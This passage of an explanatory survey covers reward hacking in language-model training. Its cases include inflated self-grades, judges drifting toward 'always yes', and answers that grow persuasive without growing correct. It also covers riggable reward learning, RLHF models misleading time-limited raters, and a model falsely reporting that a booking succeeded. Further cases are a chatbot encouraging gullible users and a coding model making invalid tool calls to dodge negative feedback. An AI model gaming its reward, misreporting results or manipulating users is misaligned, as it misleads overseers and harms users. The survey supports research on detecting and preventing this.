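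Even the short runs show signs of such a build-up. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine of 0.03 between them, against 0.001 for a random reward. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points in the run trained on votes, but stayed at 9 or 10 in the run trained on reference answers. These runs lasted 26 steps, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues did not collapse until about step 1,000. Majority vote can therefore work almost as well as an answer key for the first few dozen steps and still cause the model to collapse later.

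Neither team measured the direction of the errors during a collapse, so the reason they eventually line up is unknown. The model may learn a behavior that it applies to every question, as it does when it learns to repeat itself under an entropy reward. Wrong majority answers that began as separate mistakes on different problems would then have something in common.

Majority votes make a worse reward when they are old. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the replies at step 20 with the majority answers of the untrained model. These labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct instead of 35%), but they produced only 63% of the reference update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. When the team made 1,024 updates from a single round of votes, the majority-vote reward reached 1 and accuracy on all three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

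The papers seem to disagree about repetition. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, so they recommend fresh and varied ones. But small sets were the safest in experiments by He and colleagues. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. This may be partly because once all samples for a question agree, they earn the same reward and the update is zero. A model that trains on 32 problems soon reaches that point on most of them, whereas a model that trains on a large set keeps encountering questions on which the vote is still split.

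### When to distrust the vote

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a vote can pick a wrong answer. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, or the model may usually be right but another answer comes up more often in a small sample. More samples fix only the second problem. If a question has two possible answers, for example, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be right for a model that is right 60% of the time, but less likely for a model that is right 40% of the time.

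| Samples | Vote is correct, model right 60% of the time | Vote is correct, model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

For the second model, a larger sample makes the wrong label almost certain. Strong agreement therefore shows that another vote would probably produce the same result, not that the result is correct. In one run, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Agreement among its samples approached 100%, but almost all the winning answers were wrong throughout the run, and its accuracy fell to zero.

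Close votes, on the other hand, could easily have gone the other way by chance. Wang and colleagues designed a training method that makes more cautious updates on questions with close votes, and it equalled or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It still collapsed on the AIME problems with two of the five models they tried. They acknowledge that a method without outside information generally can't detect or correct a model that is consistently wrong.

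The correct answer often has plenty of support before it disappears. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. On problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up answering worse than before or never learned to answer, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the model rarely recovered.

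Lin and colleagues propose the *flip rate* as a warning sign that needs no reference answers. It is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. It typically rises early in training and then drops as the model settles, before accuracy visibly suffers. A falling flip rate shows that little time remains to preserve alternative answers, but not whether the model is settling on right or wrong ones.

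Their method uses this signal to reduce the reward while the winning answer keeps changing, give a small reward to any runner-up with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skip problems that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reached an average accuracy of 45.5% over four sets of problems, compared with 42.3% for ordinary majority voting. The method gets little signal from a model that starts out nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and Lin and colleagues consider it most useful when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%.

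How much damage voting does depends heavily on the model. Lin and colleagues class 54% of the 500 problems as degraded for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 0.8% for the strongest, Qwen3-4B. They class only 0.2% and 0.4%, respectively, as newly learned. The 54% figure is uncertain because they also report that Llama's average accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 44% to 52%. If the degraded problems lost 63 percentage points on average, as they state, the others would have had to gain about 90 points on average, so the two results probably don't measure the same thing.

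There is stronger reason to distrust majority vote in subjects where the same mistake affects many questions. Slips in mathematics tend to be specific to one problem, which is why they cancel out. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception about medicine would get many questions wrong for the same reason, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail in such cases. All the experiments here with majority vote used mathematics or other questions with short, definite answers, so they are little evidence that it works on other kinds of questions.

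A developer can check whether the majority answer is usually right by getting reference answers to a small random sample of the questions. A hundred would be too few to train on, but enough to show roughly how often the vote is wrong and when accuracy starts to fall while agreement rises.

### Rewards from a checker

For some tasks, the developer can replace the vote with an *external reward*, which comes from a source other than the model's own answers. A person does not have to solve each problem to provide this reward, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. Suppose seven of a model's eight samples are 3 + 5 × 7, which equals 38, and the other is the correct solution. Majority vote rewards the seven wrong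 samples, while a program that calculates each result rewards the correct one.

The same approach works for more serious problems. Finding the integral of a function can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points. A computer can also run a program against tests, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can verify in seconds a proof that took a mathematician years to find. Ordinary text is another source of external reward. A developer can hide the next word of a document and reward the model for predicting it. The word is already on the page, so the model can't earn the reward by repeating a wrong guess.

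Any of these rewards can favor a correct minority answer over a confident majority, which sharpening on a single question cannot do. But the model still learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers are wrong.

He and colleagues argue that external rewards will also scale better, because a compiler or proof checker stays just as reliable as the model improves. Either one applies the same rule to every reply, but a stronger model may be better at finding what the rule leaves out. The coding agent's tests were also an external check, and it passed them with stored answers instead of a working compiler. A proof checker leaves much less room for this, but it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. No such checker exists for an essay or a piece of advice.

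He and colleagues support external rewards with an experiment on Countdown in which the reward came from the model's own judgments of its solutions, not from a program that checks the arithmetic. These judgments became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the model had found wrong solutions that it would approve. Their accuracy then partly recovered. The share of correct solutions rose throughout, and the model ended well ahead of one trained on average log-probability.

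## Rewards a model awards by grading its own work

A developer can also use a language model's grade of its own work as the reward, as He and colleagues did on Countdown. This extends training to essays, summaries and advice, where two answers rarely match and a majority vote therefore wouldn't work. But the model can raise this reward just by giving itself a higher grade, whereas it can raise a majority-vote reward only by changing its answers.

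A program called Eurisko found a similar shortcut in the early 1980s. As Lenat describes in *EURISKO* (1983), the program looked for new ideas in fields such as number theory and circuit design by following *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. It could also write new heuristics, and it gave each one a score called its Worth. One of the first it wrote quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited, but then found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Because Eurisko's rules could rewrite any of its code, including any ordinary safeguard, Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it.

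### The self-grading problem

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, present a minimal version of the problem. The model's action is a pair $(y, g)$, where $y$ is its answer and $g$ is the grade, between 0 and 1, that it gives that answer. The intended reward is the quality of $y$, and the implemented reward is $g$. The arithmetic program earns 0.8 if it replies 102 with a grade of 0.8, and 1 if it replies 112 with a grade of 1. Africa and Ting count this as wireheading because the model controls the measurement.

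They prove that always awarding the top grade beats grading honestly. Suppose an honest grade is at most $r$ on average, with $r$ below 1 because the model's work isn't perfect. A model that always gives itself 1 has the highest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, just as every policy did under its own $r_\pi$. Now suppose the model grades itself honestly once and then does whatever earns the most. Its return is at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the single honest grade costs it at least

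$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r$$

which is more than zero. With $r$ at 0.2 and γ at 0.9, a model that always takes the top grade earns 10, one that is honest once earns at most 9.2, and one that is always honest earns at most 2.

The proof shows only that the reward stops depending on the model's work, not that the work will be bad. Early in training, the arithmetic program might give the answer 102 an average grade of 0.9 and 112 an average of 0.6. The gap of 0.3 would push it towards 102, but that push would disappear once it gave both answers a 1.

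### Asking for a grade and paying for it

Africa and Ting tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each task had three versions. In the control version, an external score was the reward and the model didn't grade itself. In the "honest" version, the model wrote a grade after each answer, but the external score was still the reward. In the "selfgrade" version, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

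When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from external scoring, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation on summaries, meaning the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. The models thus overrated their summaries even when the grade didn't affect their reward, and making it the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When it wasn't, inflation was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear.

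The "accuracy" of summaries was measured only roughly, with ROUGE, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so part of the 0.55 may reflect this penalty rather than overconfidence. The comparison between the three versions is more trustworthy, because ROUGE penalized different wording equally in all of them.

Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The more likely explanation seems to be that it could already do single-digit sums, and that a reward equal for right and wrong answers did little to weaken that ability. Africa and Ting suggest instead that a capable model may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up, but only the grade affected the reward in that version.

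The experiment covers two models and three tasks, and a model could cheat just by writing a high number. Africa and Ting expect that larger models might not cheat, or might cheat more subtly. They also warn that a model that understood how people use its grades might inflate them even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether a developer deploys it.

### Self-grading that works

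Developers had been training models on the models' own judgments for years before this experiment, often with good results. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises responses according to written principles, and its feedback is used to train a separate reward model. That reward model then stays fixed while the language model is trained with it.

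In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a language model grade its own answers instead of using a separate reward model. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-written answers and on examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of 5, with one point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity. The researchers trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the improved model graded the answers in the next round.

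Over three versions of the model, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. It also became a slightly better grader, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. However, its answers more than doubled in length, and another language model, which may favour long answers, picked the winners. The researchers also found improvement in a small comparison of their own. The model improved little in mathematics, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of its reasoning.

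The training used only differences between scores, so it didn't push this model to give itself fives. Adding a point to every answer's score would leave the same best and worst answers, and Yuan and colleagues discarded any pair with equal scores, so a model that gave everything a 5 would have had nothing to train on. The training also didn't reward the grades as outputs. In the selfgrade version of Africa and Ting's experiment, by contrast, each update made high grades more likely.

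*AudioRSI* (2026) builds relative comparison into the reward for a model that answers questions about sound recordings. A copy of the model compares the reasoning in its $K$ candidate answers, and each candidate's reward is the share of the others it beats:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r(i, j)$$

where $r(i,j)$ is 1 if candidate $i$ wins and 0 if it loses. With four candidates in a clear order, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If every comparison has one winner, the average is always 0.5, so the model can't raise all its grades together. The system adds this reward to a check of the final answer.

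Comparing answers can also make a model's judgments more accurate. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose among their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. Models that scored each solution separately often overrated wrong ones that looked plausible. Comparing solutions in pairs improved the accuracy of the final choice by up to 10%.

### Graders that become lenient

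A grader can become more lenient when the same weights write and grade the answers throughout training. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. The reward was based on how many requirements on a checklist the model judged it had met. Over 400 steps, the model's score on a test marked by simple rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

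They call this *always-yes collapse*. The model can increase its reward by following instructions better or by voting yes more often, and since both changes happen in the same weights, the training algorithm does not favour the better work. To counter this, they also trained the model to grade examples with known labels, and penalised yes votes on responses that had failed some part of the checklist. The score then rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

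A separate judge with fixed weights can't become more lenient during training, but it still has to be competent. A larger model in that role raised the score to 85.0% in a longer run, but when the judge was a fixed copy of the original model, the score ended at 73.8%, no better than where it began.

Developers can also reward a grade for being accurate instead of high. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to claim the proof was correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained the verifier on scores from mathematicians. If the verifier gives the proof a score $s$ and the model gives it $s'$, the reward is

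$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $m$ is a score for how well the model's written assessment justifies its grade. (A reply in the wrong format earns nothing.) The table gives the reward when $m$ is 1.

| Verifier's score | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Giving itself the top grade is no longer always the model's best choice. If success and failure were the only scores, a model that thinks its proof is correct with probability $p$ would expect $p$ from claiming success and $0.76p + 0.24(1-p)$ from admitting failure, so it should claim success only when $p$ is above one half. The trained model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it typically identified the real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a similar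 effect on self-assessment. Its model initially judged 4% of its answers wrong. After training that rewarded accurate judgments, it judged 21% wrong, when 29% actually were.

All this depends on the verifier, which takes the place of an answer key. The model's grade of its own work is now a prediction that can be checked against the verifier's result.

### Answers that become persuasive

A model can learn to write what a grader rates highly, even if the grader never changes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on an answer key. Using a frozen copy of the model as the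 grader made little difference.

As training continued, accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the grader the true answer to 1% of the questions was enough to keep accuracy nearly stable.

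Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a case in which training brought no improvement at any stage. Zhou trained a similar model on the same kind of problems, but had it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the answers had become more convincing. The training used pairs, preferring an accepted answer to a rejected one, which shows that relative comparison does not prevent this problem. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, and a panel of three that all had to agree still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

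Differences in how far the models could overstate their accuracy explain much of the contrast. If a model's accuracy is $a$, the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy can be at most $1 - a$, because the approval rate can't be above 1. For Zhou's model, the gap could be up to 0.8, and it reached 0.74. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. Rentschler and Roberts let their model write out its solutions, so better mathematics was probably the easiest way to get a higher grade until there was little left to gain.

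Written criteria help a grader, but a model trained against them can learn to seem to meet them. The Llama model that Yuan and colleagues began with agreed with human rankings on 65% of pairs when it added up points for separate criteria. It agreed on only 27% when it chose among descriptions of overall quality, presumably because it gave many pairs the same score. Dash and colleagues found that one of their judges recognised 87% of the requirements a response had met when it checked them one at a time, but only 48% of fully correct responses when it gave a single verdict. Yet in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against written criteria increasingly claimed to have met them, even when the required derivation was missing. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model meant to predict a computer system's output learned to add praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly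 populated". Its developers tied part of the reward to a rule-based check that praise couldn't affect.

Self-grading should work best where checking is easier than doing. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) treats this as a measurable gap between how well a model answers and how well it can tell when its answers are poor. But a model that can check an answer may not do so. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, yet it approved 72% of the wrong answers even when told to recompute each one. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before using the one it was grading, it approved 1.2% of the wrong answers.

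A judge that writes its own answer first accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its own error rate. When used as a training reward, the method approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy didn't improve. Like majority vote, the method approves mistakes that the model makes consistently. It also needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge's approvals less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Essays and summaries also have no single answer for a judge to write down and compare.

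## Rewards learned from feedback that the agent can steer

An agent that learns its reward function from people while it is acting can influence what it learns, because people's feedback depends on what the agent does. If one of the reward functions it might learn is easier to satisfy than another, the agent can gain by steering towards the easier one. It can do this by choosing whom to ask, what to show them, or whether to ask at all, whereas a self-grading model sets its own grade.

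Designers have good reason to keep people involved, because someone watching the boat circle in the lagoon could have objected that it wasn't racing, which the game score didn't measure. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what can go wrong when an agent learns from such objections while also pursuing reward.

They call the complete record of an agent's actions and observations a *history*, $h$. A *reward-learning process* ρ gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability based on the history, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with prior probabilities ξ over the possible ones. It then chooses the policy π with the highest value:

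$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R(h)$$

The history affects this value by determining both the reward $R(h)$ that each reward function assigns and how likely each reward function is to be the right one. An agent with a fixed reward function can only increase the reward that function gives, but this agent can also act so that it ends up with a reward function that gives high rewards.

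### Whom to ask about a career

In the paper's running example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and asks one parent for advice, and that parent's answer settles the choice. Banking is easier, so the banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives a reward of 1. The outcome depends on what the child knows about the parents beforehand.

| What the child knows | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | Learning process |
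|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

In the last case, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues say this isn't really learning, since the child already knew what each parent would answer. They also describe a program that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The program can get more reward by telling the user the password.

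When the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the family, and asking either parent reveals it. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, such that for every history

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

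The weaker property concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. A process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy π. If it isn't, the process is *riggable*. Everitt and colleagues call the corresponding incentive feedback tampering and analyse it with causal diagrams.

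Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's choices affect what evidence it sees, but it can't expect that evidence to shift its beliefs towards any particular environment on average, because its prior already accounts for what it might find.

The coin-toss parents show that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Asking either parent gives the average $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, so the process is unriggable. To see that it is influenceable, suppose some rule η fits it. If the mother says banker, the child becomes certain about banking, though the father might still have said either career. The rule must therefore favour banking in the environment where the mother says banker and the father says doctor. But if the child had asked the father in that same environment, the child would have become certain about medicine, so the rule would also have to favour medicine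 there, which is a contradiction. The child's choice of whom to ask determines the career whenever the parents disagree, but the child can't tell in advance which career each choice leads to.

### An agent that prefers to lose

An influence that cancels out on average can still do harm. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play in a game of chess. If it plays white, it gets a reward function that returns 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, it gets one that returns 1 when white doesn't. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

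With or without the swap, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that makes the swap earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. The definition of unriggable doesn't rule this out because it depends on how likely each reward function is, not on whether the agent gets it in the right circumstances.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties nevertheless coincide, on average, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly on a larger set of environments, with the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

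The proof works because there are usually far more possible environments than histories. This leaves a lot of freedom to assign a reward function to each environment so that the averages come out right. The only thing that could prevent a match is an average that depends on the policy, and an unriggable process has no such average. For the coin-toss parents, one assignment is:

| Environment | Reward function |
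|---|---|
| Both say banker | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| They disagree | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| Both say doctor | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first two rows is $R_B$. The child behaves as before, even though the reward is now a fact about the family.

The theorem also applies to the chess agent, which would still swap its reward functions and play to lose under some uninfluenceable process. So the agent can't control a reward function that depends only on facts about the environment, but the designer still has to make sure it depends on the right facts in the right way.

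### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose, as before, that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", but asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| | Paid by banker reward function | Paid by doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Asks the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. But a child who asks the father becomes a doctor and gets a reward of 1, while a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and gets 9. The child therefore asks the mother, accepting a guaranteed loss of 1 under both reward functions in order to be scored by the one that gives the higher reward.

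An agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty if it follows its best policy. But for any riggable process, some choice of candidate reward functions would make the best policy do so, even with the structure of the process unchanged. If a riggable process behaves sensibly, its designer may therefore just have been lucky with the candidates.

### What people would have said

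Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on what people *would have* said if the agent had behaved in some standard way. They compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't change that reward. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour can write its own. The third instruction is to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

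This works for any reward-learning process ρ. The designer chooses a default policy π, and the probability of each reward function in environment μ becomes

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

They tested the remedy on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and is worth 10 to a banker, while a stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it visits first, and treats the two careers as equally likely until then. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer the mother would give if the agent walked straight to her. The table shows the reward each agent learned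 to expect, and the reward the standard agent actually earned if the mother's answer is taken as correct.

| What the agent knows | Standard agent's behaviour | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
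| Answers are separate coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent walks five steps instead of one to hear an answer it could already predict, because only a spoken answer counts. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either would settle the question in favour of medicine, and the money is worth half of 10 to it while the question stays open. In the third, it prefers the father because he is closer, and whenever he and the mother disagree, it gets no reward and still incurs the step costs.

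The drawback of this remedy is that the designer has to settle the learning process before the agent starts, including whose answer counts and which default policy to assume. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent's behaviour affects what they change. Yet people usually discover that a reward function is wrong by watching an agent pursue it. Their corrections, such as one to stop a boat circling in a lagoon, would come through the same channel that the agent can exploit. Closing that channel in advance leaves any mistakes in the process uncorrected.

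The designer also has to define the terms. If an agent must follow what its mother would say if asked, it needs to know what counts as its mother and as asking. Otherwise it might accept an answer to a leading question, or one from a recording. Outside a small grid, the agent usually can't observe what someone would have said, so it needs a good model of that person.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. Decoupled approval is one attempt to weaken the link between the agent's actions and the feedback it receives. People give feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes.

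### Raters who can't check the work

Developers of language models commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has two stages. First, people compare answers that the language model has written, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes but can't add new ones. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that the language model also influences the reward earlier, because people compare its outputs and its habits therefore shape what the reward model learns. If developers repeat the two stages with each new version, the process comes closer to an agent that learns and acts at the same time.

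Unlike the child, a language model doesn't have to plan any of this. Training makes approved replies more likely, whether they were good or only looked good.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge the output of two small models before and after such training. One group of raters saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the answer it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another group had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. For programming, training rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks raters tended to make.

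| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward learned from general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. In the top row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after. The trained model selected or invented evidence for its answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the raters' tests despite being wrong.

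The raters had limited time, and more would probably have helped them. But ratings are often collected in a hurry, and a new reward model trained on these ratings would have learned from worse judgments than the old one did.

### Users who can't see the result

Users can take as long as they want to judge a model's work, but they may not be able to see what it did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in bad weather.

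In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some of these users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage this group and give the other users sensible advice, even when the group made up only 2% of users.

A hypothetical example shows why a few gullible users are enough to change what the model learns. Suppose that 2% of users are gullible, and that 90% of them approve of encouragement and 30% approve of honest advice. Among everyone else, 10% approve of encouragement and 80% approve of honest advice. If the model must treat everyone alike, honest advice earns an average approval of 0.790 and encouragement earns 0.116, so the model does best by being honest. If it can tell the two groups apart, it does best by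 encouraging the gullible users and giving everyone else honest advice, which raises the average to 0.802. A developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users were exaggerated, but their result holds even if only a small minority of real users behave this way. The remedies they tried were unreliable. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but in some settings the trained model then learned subtler manipulation.

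Even without manipulation, a user who can't see the result is a poor source of reward. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained them every night on the attempts a judge accepted. One judge, a separate model with fixed weights, read only the request and the user's reaction.

On shopping tasks, where users knew what they had received, an early version of this judge classified polite resignation as approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the models trained on failures the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes. Those runs then declined, apparently because there were too few lessons, although the lessons stayed accurate.

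On customer-service tasks, customers saw the conversation but not the database that the model was supposed to change. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Reading the reactions better would not have helped, because the customers didn't know the attempts had failed.

### Feedback the model can avoid

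Programmers can usually see whether code works, so their reactions are a better reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on these reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

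But Composer also learned to avoid being judged, much as the agent on the grid avoided its parents. Cursor's training program originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, so those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

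The engineers began counting broken requests as failures, and changed the reward function when they noticed the model was editing less and less. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, but having real users did not prevent either of these tricks. The engineers caught the drop in editing because they tracked how often the model edited as well as how much reward it earned.

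This kind of repair is a human correction at run time, which in theory makes a process riggable, but it is still better than leaving the fault in place. Corrections are dangerous when they rely on the same reactions the model has learned to produce.

### Reactions that reward the wrong thing

Users can also reward behavior a developer didn't want even when they see everything the model does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would receive a heart from a user. About one in a thousand did. They then trained two chatbots partly on these predictions. In live tests, the chatbot trained with more weight on the predictions received 28% more hearts than a version trained without them, and the other received 9.7% more.

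People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot trained hardest for hearts used the word in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The goodbyes exploited a flaw in the reward model, but the extra hearts came from real people. If Meta trained its next reward model on them, that model would learn from reactions this chatbot had helped to produce.

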